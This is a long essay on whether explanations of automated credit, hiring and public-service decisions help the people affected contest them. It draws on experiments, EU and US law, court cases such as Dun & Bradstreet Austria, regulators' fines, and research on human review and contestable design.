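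Participants who blamed the system more didn't necessarily blame people less. Those whose comments held the machine at fault blamed it about 1.8 points more than others did, and also blamed the developer 0.3 points more. But those who stressed that people had programmed it blamed the machine 1.0 point less and the developer 0.5 points more, so some participants treated the two as alternatives. These correlations don't show what would happen if a developer deliberately presented its system as at fault.

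The content of the explanation mattered more than its presence. When it revealed discrimination, people blamed the developer more, which gives developers a reason to choose explanations that hide discrimination. John-Mathews's counterfactuals, which left out gender, show how they could do this without stating anything false. The 2023 paper suggests that a developer who wants to escape blame would have to choose its explanations deliberately, because just providing one doesn't help.

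An older experiment found, by contrast, that people blamed machines' users less when the machines explained why they had made a mistake. This finding comes from the 2023 paper's summary of what appears to be *Who Should I Blame?* (Kim and Hinds, 2006), a study of people and robots.

The 2023 experiments didn't measure how much blame people thought Taylor deserved, so they can't show whether explanations shift blame to decision subjects. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a study by the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, provides some indirect evidence. People who received more information about how a credit algorithm worked were more confident in their ability to judge its decisions but, on average, judged them worse. This supports the claim that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, but not that anyone blames people for having it. Researchers could test for blame-shifting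 directly by describing an applicant whom a lender refuses twice, varying whether she received a counterfactual the first time and whether she could have followed it, and asking participants who was to blame for the second refusal.

In medicine, blame often falls on the professional user. *From Assistance to Autonomy* cites surveys in which the public mostly held doctors responsible for harm from AI-assisted care, while doctors more often held developers and institutions liable. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients wanted a doctor to be answerable for every decision. Doctors accepted this but pointed out they don't control how the tools work. The loan officer who reviews Mara's refusal is in a similar position. If he reads an explanation that should have made him suspicious and still approves the refusal, he can't claim he had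 no warning. Blaming him would be fair if he had the time and authority to investigate, but not if the lender gave him two minutes per case.

### The transparency fallacy

Even if nobody blames Mara, an explanation can leave her to do the lender's checking. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) warn of a "transparency fallacy", the mistaken belief that people can control automated systems by using individual rights to explanation. They compare this to online consent, where people accept privacy policies that few read and nobody can negotiate, and their clicks are used to justify collecting their data without giving them real control. A lender could similarly point out that every applicant receives reasons, and treat a lack of complaints as evidence that its decisions are sound. Edwards and Veale think explanations may be worse than consent in one respect, because an explanation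 may not be meaningful enough to help even a well-equipped person.

*Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018) develops the argument and warns that rights which are too hard to use "give the illusion that something has been done". Some problems are also invisible to any one person. Suppose a lender refuses 400 of 1,000 women and 300 of 1,000 men who are equally likely to repay. At the men's rate, it would have refused 100 fewer women. Each refused woman sees only her own letter, which may correctly describe her income and debts, so she can't tell whether she is one of the extra 100.

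Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* questions the broader assumption that people who can see inside a system can govern it. Several of the ten limits it describes concern what happens after an institution discloses something. Exposure may change nothing if the institution is immune to public shame and nobody has the power to act. An institution can also release so much material that the important part is hard to find. And disclosure puts a heavy burden on individuals, who have to look for the information, interpret it and work out why it matters. Ananny and Crawford would examine the people and institutions around a system as well as its software. Even if Mara understood the lender's whole formula, she wouldn't know who had chosen it or who could change it.

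### What it costs to use an explanation

In Europe, people can ask an organisation for the personal data it holds about them. Edwards and Veale report that these requests take enormous time and persistence, and that mainly journalists and insiders use them effectively. People who want to go further often can't get legal aid, and the data protection authorities that are supposed to represent them may lack staff and expertise. Edwards and Veale don't give figures for the time and effort involved, but an invented example shows why giving up can be reasonable.

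Suppose the loan is worth €600 to Mara. Requesting her file, collecting payslips and writing a complaint would take 8 hours, costing her €15 an hour in lost earnings, and an adviser would charge €150, for a total of €270. If she knows only that one refusal in ten is wrong, and that a complaint succeeds whenever the refusal is wrong, her expected gain before costs is 0.1 × €600 = €60. Complaining makes financial sense only if her chance of success is at least 45%. If the lender's letter included the income it had recorded, she would see that her second job was missing and that complaining was clearly worthwhile, but she would still have to cover the €270 first.

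Leaving the checking to applicants also wastes time. If 1,000 refused applicants each spent 8 hours checking, they would spend 8,000 hours to find 100 mistakes. A lender that could check each file in half an hour would need 500 hours. But the lender has less reason to check, because the applicants suffer much of the harm from its mistakes.

People with paid leave, savings and a friend who is a lawyer can use an explanation more easily than people who have just lost a benefit, although the second group may have more at stake. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) classifies decision subjects as typically knowing little about either the technology or the field in which the decision is made, whereas a banker knows banking. In John-Mathews's experiment, people without higher education were also less likely to react to the sexism.

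People with unusual circumstances may be at a further disadvantage. A simplified explanation of a complex model tends to leave out exceptional cases, and Edwards and Veale worry that people in such cases may be the most likely to ask for an explanation. They knew of no research that had tested this. They also point out that a remedy often comes too late for the person who sought it. A family that wins back a housing benefit after six months may already have lost its home.

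### When explanations lead back to the institution

Supporters of explanation argue that opacity lets institutions escape responsibility. *Diffused responsibility*, which discusses AI systems that support medical decisions, says an error could come from the learning process, biased training data, the way someone collected the data, or the person using the system. Even the designers may struggle to identify the source, so each party can blame another. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of research, found that opaque systems make harm harder to investigate. In Mara's case, seeing her recorded income would let her trace a mistake in it to whoever compiled her file. If the file were accurate, seeing the formula would let her direct her complaint to the people who approved it.

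The 2023 experiments partly support this argument, because explanations that revealed discrimination made people blame the developer and the institution more. A loan experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School suggests that decision-makers understand this risk of blame. Participants acting as lending officers reviewed real requests for $10,000 and often chose not to see why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the explanation could have revealed the influence of race or gender (Rand, 2026, *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*).

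In the AEA RCT Registry's *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment*, a plan that appears to describe the same experiment, some participants had a financial stake in whether the loans were repaid. According to Harvard D3, a research institute, this stake affected how often people avoided explanations, but the effect almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' demographic information. The participants seem to have been avoiding evidence that they were profiting from discrimination. They would have had little reason to do so if explanations placed responsibility only on applicants.

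But these explanations were for the lending officers, who could still change the decision. Mara's position is weaker. The critics' case is strongest when a lender explains only her shortcomings, leaves her to act alone and treats her silence as agreement. Explanations are more likely to make the lender accountable when they cover its data and rules, and when they reach someone who can demand a response, such as a court or regulator.

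If the letter includes the income the lender recorded, Mara can prove the lender's mistake, but if she overlooks the figure, the lender can say she had her chance to correct it. Lima and colleagues want the law to settle each party's duties before a system goes into use. The lender would then remain responsible for keeping accurate records, whether or not Mara noticed the error.

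## What does the law require explanations to do?

European law requires Mara's lender to keep accurate records about her, and she can ask for a copy. If software alone refused her, the lender must also explain how the software reached that decision. In the United States, a refused applicant has a right to know the lender's main reasons, whether or not a computer was involved. These rules have different purposes, and a lender can sometimes comply with the wording of a rule without achieving its purpose.

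### Explanations for challenging a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a 1978 French law that barred courts from relying on automated processing alone when assessing human behaviour.

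Article 22 lets a company leave such a decision to software only if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

For years, scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Goodman and Flaxman thought it did, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and the philosopher Luciano Floridi disagreed because the phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in Recital 71 of the GDPR. Recitals are introductory notes that help courts interpret a law but aren't binding, and lawmakers had removed the right to an explanation from the binding articles. Selbst and the legal scholar Julia Powles wanted the debate to focus less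 on the label and more on what the GDPR expressly requires and why.

The dispute mattered in practice because, if Mara were entitled only to a general description of the lender's system, the lender could send every applicant the same leaflet. An explanation of her own refusal would have to cover what the system did with her data.

It was also unclear who had to explain. Many banks buy credit scores from agencies such as SCHUFA in Germany. An agency could claim that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision, while the bank might not know how the agency had calculated it. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The agency then also has duties under Article 22. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing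 by the law firm Arthur Cox, the SCHUFA judgment left open how much an agency must tell people about the logic behind its scores.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The next case answered that question. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known in court as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit too poor. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", and it went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more.

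CK won in 2019. The City of Vienna was supposed to enforce the ruling, but it decided that the agency had already told her enough, although the agency had told her nothing more since. She sued again. The second court saw clear signs that the agency's information was wrong, because it showed CK to have very good credit.

That court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert listed the data the agency had used about her, its formula, the value it had given to each of her facts, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR required, and it answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

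The Court found in Article 15(1)(h) "a genuine right to an explanation", which covers both how the system works and the result it reached about the person. It interpreted this binding article partly by relying on Recital 71, whose wording Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi considered non-binding. The Court held that the main purpose of the right is to let people give their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

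A company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, and the company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because most people couldn't follow either one.

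The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible story that doesn't match what the system did, so the right also protects respect for the person as a reasoner, discussed earlier. If the agency's real assessment of CK differed from the favourable one it showed her, it had to explain the difference.

The Court's objection to formulas depends on their complexity. Mara's lender could probably comply by sending her its three-term formula with a worked calculation. A lender with hundreds of inputs would need to send something shorter, so it would again have to choose what to leave out.

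The Court suggested that the Austrian court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which does not fit well with the purpose the Court had just described. Telling Mara that a higher income would have changed the lender's decision, for example, would not reveal that the lender's file omitted her second job.

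A different part of Article 15, the general right of access to personal data, deals with that problem. The Court of Justice of the European Union noted that people can use this right to check whether their data are correct. If Mara asked for her file as well as an explanation, she would see both the mistake and its importance. If the lender sent only the counterfactual, she would have to think of requesting the file herself.

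### Trade secrets

Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a company's business or trade secrets. The Court held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a general rule. A company that considers the information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Secrecy shouldn't be a reason to refuse the person all information.

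Idaho used a claim of trade secrecy to stop people examining the formula that set their care budgets. An EU company that makes such a claim has to let an outsider judge it, so the company no longer decides for itself. The outsider can also check whether the explanation is true, which CK could not easily do herself. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum that every company must disclose.

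Getting that far takes persistence, as the Court's judgment came more than five years after CK first won. Later cases may move faster. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the judgment in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

### When a person makes the final decision

The GDPR's right to an explanation applies only when software makes the decision alone, which leaves a large gap. European regulators have said that human involvement must be more than "a token review", so the right still applies if a loan officer approves every recommendation. But it may not apply if the officer gives real thought to each case, even if he usually accepts the system's mistakes, as people in several experiments did. The SCHUFA judgment narrows the gap for scores that a lender relies on heavily.

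A newer law closes much of the gap for consumer loans. Article 18(8) of the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), an applicant can ask for human intervention, a clear explanation, a chance to express her view, and a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision.

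This rule is better suited to challenging a decision than a duty only to explain, because it includes a right to a review. If Mara sends her payslips, the lender has to reconsider her case, though it would be reviewing its own decision.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers more kinds of decision, including hiring. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask the organisation to explain what part the system played and "the main elements of the decision taken". Unlike an explanation of the model alone, the organisation's answer should include what it did with the model's output. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so its main value is likely to be outside lending.

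It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act a few days earlier, left Article 86 unchanged but postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules for classifying systems as high-risk for uses such as lending and hiring.

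The texts support two readings of when the right takes effect. Article 86 refers to systems on a list that is already part of the Act, which suggests that the right exists now. But a system may not legally count as high-risk until the classification rules apply, in which case the right covers no systems before then.

Under the amended Act, organisations that use a high-risk system introduced before the new date generally have no duties unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If this exemption extends to Article 86, a private employer could avoid explaining its decisions for years by continuing to use an old system.

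French law has gone further for public bodies since 2016. If an algorithm contributed to an official decision about someone, they can ask how much it contributed, what data it used, where the data came from, and how the authority weighted the factors in their case. The law makes exceptions for matters such as national security. A benefits claimant could use this information to dispute the facts and to question why one factor counted for so much.

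The GDPR may change. European regulators read Article 22 as a ban with exceptions, so it protects people even if they never invoke it. Rijo reports that the European Commission has tried to change that reading. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) wrote in the summer that the broader package of changes to EU data and privacy law was still in the legislative process.

The United Kingdom has already loosened its version. Since 5 February 2026, it has generally allowed significant automated decisions as long as the organisation provides safeguards. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

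### Reasons for refused applicants in the United States

US credit law has required lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit since the 1970s. When Congress introduced this requirement, a Senate committee expected it to discourage discrimination, show refused applicants where they fell short, and give them a chance to correct mistakes. These purposes include helping applicants decide what to do next and giving them grounds to challenge a decision.

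Regulation B, which puts the law into practice, requires a lender's principal reasons to be specific. Mara's lender can't just tell her that she didn't reach the required score or meet its internal standards. The rule applies to human decisions and to automated ones, however complex the model, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a loan officer.

But the rule only partly achieves each of its purposes. Mara can learn from "length of employment" what counted against her, but not how many more years she needs. And because lenders may choose which applicants to compare her with, a letter can comply with the rule and still omit income, in which case she has no reason to check the income in her file.

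The effect on discrimination is harder to judge. A lender that has to state its reasons must find out what they are, and might notice that one is indefensible. But an applicant can't detect a pattern of discrimination from her own letter alone.

Some states are adding rules for automated decisions beyond credit. On 6 October 2026, Colorado's Department of Law published an interim draft of the rules that will implement the state's Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act. *Making review rights usable* (2026), Contestability's summary of a comment that the researcher Kerry Thornhill filed on the draft, shows how much depends on its wording.

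If an employer tells a rejected applicant only that it considered "employment information", she has nothing to investigate. If it tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record or question the requirement. Thornhill also wants institutions to separate the factors behind a system's output from their own reasons for acting on it. For example, Mara's income helps explain why she scored 14, but only the lender can explain why it requires 20.

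California approved its rules in September 2025, and businesses must comply with the ones on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. People will then be able to ask a business about the logic behind a significant automated decision and the outcome in their case. As in Europe, how much they learn will depend largely on how specific the answers have to be.

### What regulators have punished

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it had deactivated drivers' accounts, the largest fine for automated decisions so far. The authority found that Uber's systems had suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings, without any human involvement. This is according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case. A driver with a blocked account couldn't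 earn money from the platform.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the authority found Uber had broken the ban on fully automated decisions and, separately, had not adequately informed drivers about them. The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022. Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the fine was the second-largest under the GDPR and that Uber would appeal. Uber strongly disagreed with the decision and said its policies included human reviews.

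The case began in 2020, when the French human rights association Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. A joint complaint avoids some of the burdens that make it sensible for one person to give up. The case still took six years, and the fine doesn't by itself restore anyone's lost earnings. It also doesn't settle how good an explanation of a particular suspension has to be, because the authority objected mainly to the absence of human involvement. A separate EU law on platform work, which member states had to put into effect by 2 December 2026, gives such workers an explicit right to an explanation.

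Two Italian decisions on a refused loan show an even more basic obstacle. An employee of the Italian post office, Poste Italiane, applied for a loan from Deutsche Bank through the post office's portal. She complained that when the bank refused her, it entered her income and existing debts in a shared system where her colleagues could see them.

On 7 October 2026 Italy's data protection authority fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026) explains that their privacy notices should have told the applicant that each company would receive her data. The bank said that applicants learn only the final outcome, through Poste, and don't see its analysis of their credit.

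The authority did not find that the refusal was automated or assess whether the bank had given adequate reasons, so these fines are not evidence that regulators enforce the right to an explanation. They do show that an applicant may not know which company made the decision or holds the file, and so may not know whom to ask for an explanation.

Regulators can also look for problems that no single letter would reveal. Under the amended AI Act, public bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can obtain documentation about AI systems through the authorities that supervise the market. An equality body could use it to investigate whether a lender refuses too many women. Such investigations serve public accountability better than individual explanations do, provided the documentation is informative and the body has staff who can analyse it.

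### Do technical explanations satisfy the law?

A lender that has to explain a complex model may use LIME, SHAP or a program that generates counterfactuals. SmarterArticles reports that the Polish legal scholar Łukasz Górski considers such technical explanations a "regulatory fiction". Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber reviewed research meant to connect the law with explainable AI and found that most of it fails to do so.

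An explanation could comply with a rule and still not help Mara. Suppose the lender's file again omits her second job.

| What Mara might receive | Legal basis | Would it reveal the missing income? |
|---|---|---|
| "Length of employment" and "debt" as the principal reasons | Regulation B, if she lived in the US | No |
| "With €15,000 more income, you would have got the loan" | GDPR Article 15(1)(h), if a court accepts a counterfactual | Not by itself |
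| "Our scoring system determined the refusal, mainly because of your income" | AI Act Article 86, if it applies | Not by itself |
| A copy of her file, showing an income of €40,000 | GDPR Article 15, general right of access | Yes, if she notices the figure |
| A review of the assessment | Consumer Credit Directive Article 18(8) | Yes, if the reviewer checks her payslips |

The two most useful items require no explanation method. Górski's phrase therefore fits a lender that sends a chart or a counterfactual and considers its duty done. It fits less well if the applicant also receives her file and a proper review, because she can then use the explanation to decide which figure to check.

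Freiesleben and colleagues agree that technical explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. But they think the law already gives people more than that. Article 22 lets people express their point of view, which could include submitting facts that the model never considered. An explanation could also be what-if access to the model, or information about how often equally good models disagree about the person, because it need not come from a method such as LIME. They argue that Recital 71 supports this because it calls on companies to use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data and minimise errors.

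Freiesleben and colleagues describe these rights as arguable, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment supports some more than others. It clearly supports access to one's own data. It could plausibly extend to what-if access, since the Court was willing to accept information about how changes in the data would affect the result. But a company could read the same passage as permission to send one counterfactual of its own choosing, which Freiesleben and colleagues would consider inadequate.

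Disagreement between models is the hardest to fit into the judgment. The Court requires companies to explain the procedure they "actually applied", and a lender that used one model did not apply the 99 others it might have trained. Recital 71 may require the lender to reduce errors without requiring it to tell Mara how uncertain her result was. A court could still decide that she needs this information, because the purpose of the right is to let her contest the refusal effectively.

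Companies can also object that they would have to train extra models, reveal more about how their systems work and pay staff to consider what applicants send in. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest a decision could become meaningless without such evidence, and that a company that can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. That reply is strongest for decisions such as Uber's removal of drivers, where the company saves money by not using human reviewers and the driver loses his income. It is weaker for a €10 phone contract, where a full review could cost more than the company would earn from the customer.

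## What would give affected people more control?

European law offers people who face automated decisions an explanation, human involvement and a way to contest the result. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested how all three affect people's views of a refusal. Their 267 participants read about Kim, whose online loan application a bank had rejected. Some learned how much each fact had counted and what would have changed the result. Some read that a bank employee checked decisions when the system was unsure. Some read that Kim couldn't appeal, others that Kim could object and send more information to the same system, and others that Kim could appeal to someone new, who would decide again using the original information.

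Explanations raised participants' ratings of the information Kim received, and both appeals raised their ratings of the procedure. Human oversight had no measurable effect on ratings of the procedure. But even with an appeal, participants on average disagreed that Kim had a voice or any influence over the outcome.

| Appeal available to Kim | Voice in the process (−3 to 3) | Influence over the outcome (−3 to 3) |
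|---|---|---|
| None | −1.84 | −1.69 |
| Same system, new information | −0.81 | −1.21 |
| New person, original information | −0.65 | −1.30 |

Neither appeal combined new information with a new decision maker, and Mara might need both. If the lender's file omits her second job, a new decision maker who uses the same file will repeat the mistake. The oversight in the experiment might not have helped her either. Her score is far below the lender's requirement, so the system might be confident about refusing her and never send her file to an employee.

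The experiment measured how fair the process seemed to people with nothing at stake. Yurrita Semperena's thesis, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (2025), also examines what people need in order to contest a decision. *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 21 people who had rented out their homes, about a system that Amsterdam had designed to detect illegal holiday rentals. An explanatory letter provides little of what they wanted, which was to talk to someone who could help them make sense of a decision, to have support from the city and from other people in their position, and to know who was responsible.

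### What each proposal requires

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to give people more control. They differ in what Mara could do and whose help she would need.

| Proposal | What Mara could do | Who must cooperate | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain how and why the system was built | Question a rule, such as 4 points for income | Developer and lender | Recording reasons throughout development |
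| Design explanations around legal options | See which rights she has and what evidence to keep | Lender and lawyers | Legal work, repeated when the law changes |
| Human review with authority to reverse | Get the loan if her payslips prove a mistake | Lender's staff | Staff time for each appeal |
| Representatives and advocacy groups | Share experts, money and evidence with others | A union, charity or equality body | Fees and organisers' time |
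| Outside audits | Benefit if an auditor finds a fault that affects many people | Lender, or a regulator that can compel it | Expertise and access to the system |
| A say in design | Influence the rules before the lender applies them | Developer and lender | Participants' time and slower development |

### Explaining the choices behind a system

*Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) proposes explaining the choices people made while developing and introducing a system. Mara might learn from a description of the data that the lender trained its model on ten years of past loans. A process explanation would add why the lender chose those loans, which groups were missing from them and what harm that might cause. The woman who returned to work after caring for her children could find out whether anyone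 had considered career breaks before giving so much weight to years in the job.

In the experiment about Kim, 51 of the 134 participants who received an explanation asked for more information about the process or the system. But 23 warned that more information could make the explanation harder to understand.

Process explanations are also hard to produce. Developers may not notice that removing unusual cases from a dataset is a choice that needs a reason. Many choices result from negotiations between teams, and staff need time and encouragement from management to record them. A company could invent respectable reasons afterwards, so records made at the time would be more convincing. Yurrita and her co-authors did not test whether these explanations help anyone win a challenge.

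*Legally-Informed Explainable AI* (Mansi, Karusala and Riedl, 2025) starts from what people can do under the law. It distinguishes information about someone's rights from information that could serve as evidence. A sentence telling Mara about her right to a review is information about her rights, while the €40,000 income in her file could serve as evidence. Her lawyer may need different information. The paper cites research on public defenders who had performance evaluations of forensic software but still struggled to build a case against it.

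They also point out that companies have an incentive to help doctors use and question AI systems, but much less to help patients. A lender similarly gains little from telling Mara how to build a case against it. So a regulator would probably have to require legally useful explanations, or someone independent of the lender would have to write them.

### Do human reviewers correct mistakes?

A review can get Mara the loan if the reviewer notices the mistake and has the authority to reverse the decision. Research since 2025 gives reasons to doubt that reviewers reliably notice and correct such mistakes.

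In an experiment by researchers at the European Commission, 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI that either discriminated or was designed to be fair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

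These professionals went against the advice almost half the time, but they rejected fair and discriminatory advice equally often, which doesn't remove discrimination. A lender therefore can't prove its reviews work just by showing that staff often overrule the system.

Other research suggests that reviewers may miss the worst errors. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites a finding by Sele and Chugunova that people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. CU Boulder Today's *Think a human reviewer can catch an AI mistake?* (2026) describes a study of facial recognition in which people varied widely in how well they could tell faces apart. An organisation that relies on people to check matches should probably test this ability before giving them the job.

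The strongest evidence for human review comes from real child protection cases. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment in which staff used an algorithm to help decide which families to investigate. Their decisions showed smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status than the algorithm's decisions alone would have. They also improved on decisions staff made without the algorithm. For disparities in health, the advantage over the algorithm alone wasn't statistically significant. The field experiment deserves particular weight because most empirical studies of oversight use artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes.

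All of this research studies people who make decisions with an algorithm's help, before anyone has complained. Someone reviewing Mara's appeal would have an easier task, because Mara could send her payslips and point to the wrong figure. But the reviewer would need enough time to read the payslips, and permission to approve a loan that the system had refused.

An appeal also reaches cases that routine oversight misses. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines AI in public services, stresses that oversight depends on which outputs reach reviewers as well as on the reviewers' competence. If Mara can start a review herself, someone will look at her file even if the lender's software didn't select it for review.

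### Designing systems that people can dispute

In *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, Alfrink (2024) studies how to design public systems so that people can contest their decisions. One of his cases shows how little an explanation can achieve without control. Some of Amsterdam's public charging stations for electric cars vary their speed with the supply of solar power. Designers developed a display that explained the current speed, but drivers still had difficulty planning around it. The information came at the wrong time and in the wrong form, and drivers had little control over the station.

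In another case, Amsterdam introduced cars with cameras that read number plates and check whether drivers have paid for parking. The city realised only afterwards that some unpaid stops might deserve an exemption, for example when someone was unloading at the kerb. It then had a person check each suspected violation. It also created a web page where drivers could see the photographs and object to a fine.

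The photographs explain the fine and give the driver evidence, which she can use on the same page. Mara's lender could similarly show the income it has on record for her beside a button for uploading payslips. But the parking system gained these features only after launch. The city could have learned about kerbside stops earlier by asking parents and delivery drivers.

### Teachers in Houston and drivers in Amsterdam

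Houston's school district rated teachers using a formula, owned by the software company SAS, that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. A low score could contribute to dismissal. Teachers received their scores and general information about the method, but not the code and data they needed to check the calculation. The district said that correcting one teacher's data would mean recalculating everyone's scores, which would be expensive and could change other teachers' results.

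The Houston Federation of Teachers union and several teachers sued in 2014. The lawsuit gave their expert more access to the system than any teacher had, but the expert still couldn't fully reproduce the scores. In 2017 a federal judge rejected most of their claims but allowed a trial on the claim that the district had denied them due process, because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them fired. The district settled that October. It agreed not to dismiss teachers using scores they couldn't verify, and paid $237,000 towards the union's legal costs.

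Proof that nobody could check the scores helped the teachers, though the explanations they received didn't reveal a mistake in anyone's score. They could use that proof because the US Constitution protects many public employees from losing their jobs without a fair procedure, and because their union could pay for lawyers and an expert. Mara has no such constitutional claim against a private lender.

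Drivers relied on the GDPR when they took the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to court in Amsterdam. They wanted to know how software had set their pay, allocated their work and, for some, led to the closure of their accounts. The App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, an organisation that helps workers obtain their data, supported them.

In March 2021 the district court ordered Ola to explain automated deductions from drivers' earnings. But it rejected many of the requests to Uber, and accepted Uber's claim that its staff had decided to close the accounts. An appeal court largely sided with the drivers in April 2023. It found that human involvement in the closures it examined had been little more than symbolic, and ordered the companies to disclose much more about their systems. Later that year a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for not fully complying.

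The drivers mainly won explanations, whereas the teachers won a change in how the district could treat them. The explanations could help drivers dispute a deduction or compare their treatment with that of others, but the drivers needed a union, a court and financial penalties to get them. The Dutch regulator's 2026 fine against Uber likewise followed a joint complaint.

Acting together can also reveal a pattern that no single person could see. In one case Stewart describes, a US employment agency examined results across many applicants and showed that iTutorGroup's hiring software had filtered out people over 55. The company settled for $365,000. But evidence is useful only if the law recognises the complaint. In all six of Stewart's cases about online platforms, the challengers had full access to evidence about the algorithm and still lost, because US law shielded the platforms from liability.

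### Who decides whom explanations serve?

In *Making Power Explicable in AI*, Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) argue that explanations often fail the public because the people who set the goals of technical work also decide whom its results will serve. They cite a 2020 study that found most organisations using explanation methods did so to help engineers debug models. In a separate study of 12 people working on AI for social good, many said they used explanations mainly to help publish papers.

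In their own research, Jin and colleagues tested explanations of AI predictions about brain tumours. The method coloured the parts of a scan that had influenced the prediction, but one neurosurgeon called the colours "totally useless without text". They see this as a sign that researchers had not designed the method around its users. They trace such failures to an imbalance of power, and recommend that developers ask whom each design choice serves and whom it puts at risk. They also want researchers to study the limitations of algorithms as thoroughly as their performance.

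The examples show that many explanations don't suit the people who receive them, but don't prove that power is the root cause. Debugging is a legitimate use, and engineers can easily test explanations on themselves. Neurosurgeons have power in a hospital, yet the method failed them too. They lacked influence over the research goals, which supports a narrower version of the argument. Refused applicants have even less influence, and unlike doctors, they can't decline to use the system.

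Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023), who develop explanation methods, make a similar concession in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0*, a manifesto listing 27 open problems. They accept that explainability alone can't make AI trustworthy or correct the imbalance of power between companies and individuals.

Giving affected people a say in design could address the problem earlier. For a project on AI in hiring, researchers held discussions with 167 people at increased risk of discrimination in seven European countries, according to WIDE+'s *Online Roundtable Increasing Transparency to reduce Discrimination in AI assisted Hiring* (2025). Such discussions can reveal problems that developers wouldn't think of, but participants have no control if the developer can ignore what they say. An employer could commit to answering each recommendation publicly, or give workers' representatives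 a vote on whether to adopt the system.

Taking part also requires time that many people don't have. Equality bodies, which help victims of discrimination, can represent them, but WIDE+ (2025) reports that even their European network finds work on AI standards very time-consuming. Refused loan applicants would be harder to organise than teachers or drivers, because they don't know one another and may never deal with the lender again.

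Outside auditors could examine the system on behalf of affected people. The US digital rights group EFF's statement *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026) calls for government systems to be auditable. It treats transparency as only a beginning, to be accompanied by fair procedures and assessments of likely harm. Audits can find faults that affect many applicants, but Mara would still need a review to correct her own file.

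### Gaming, secrecy and the cost of appeals

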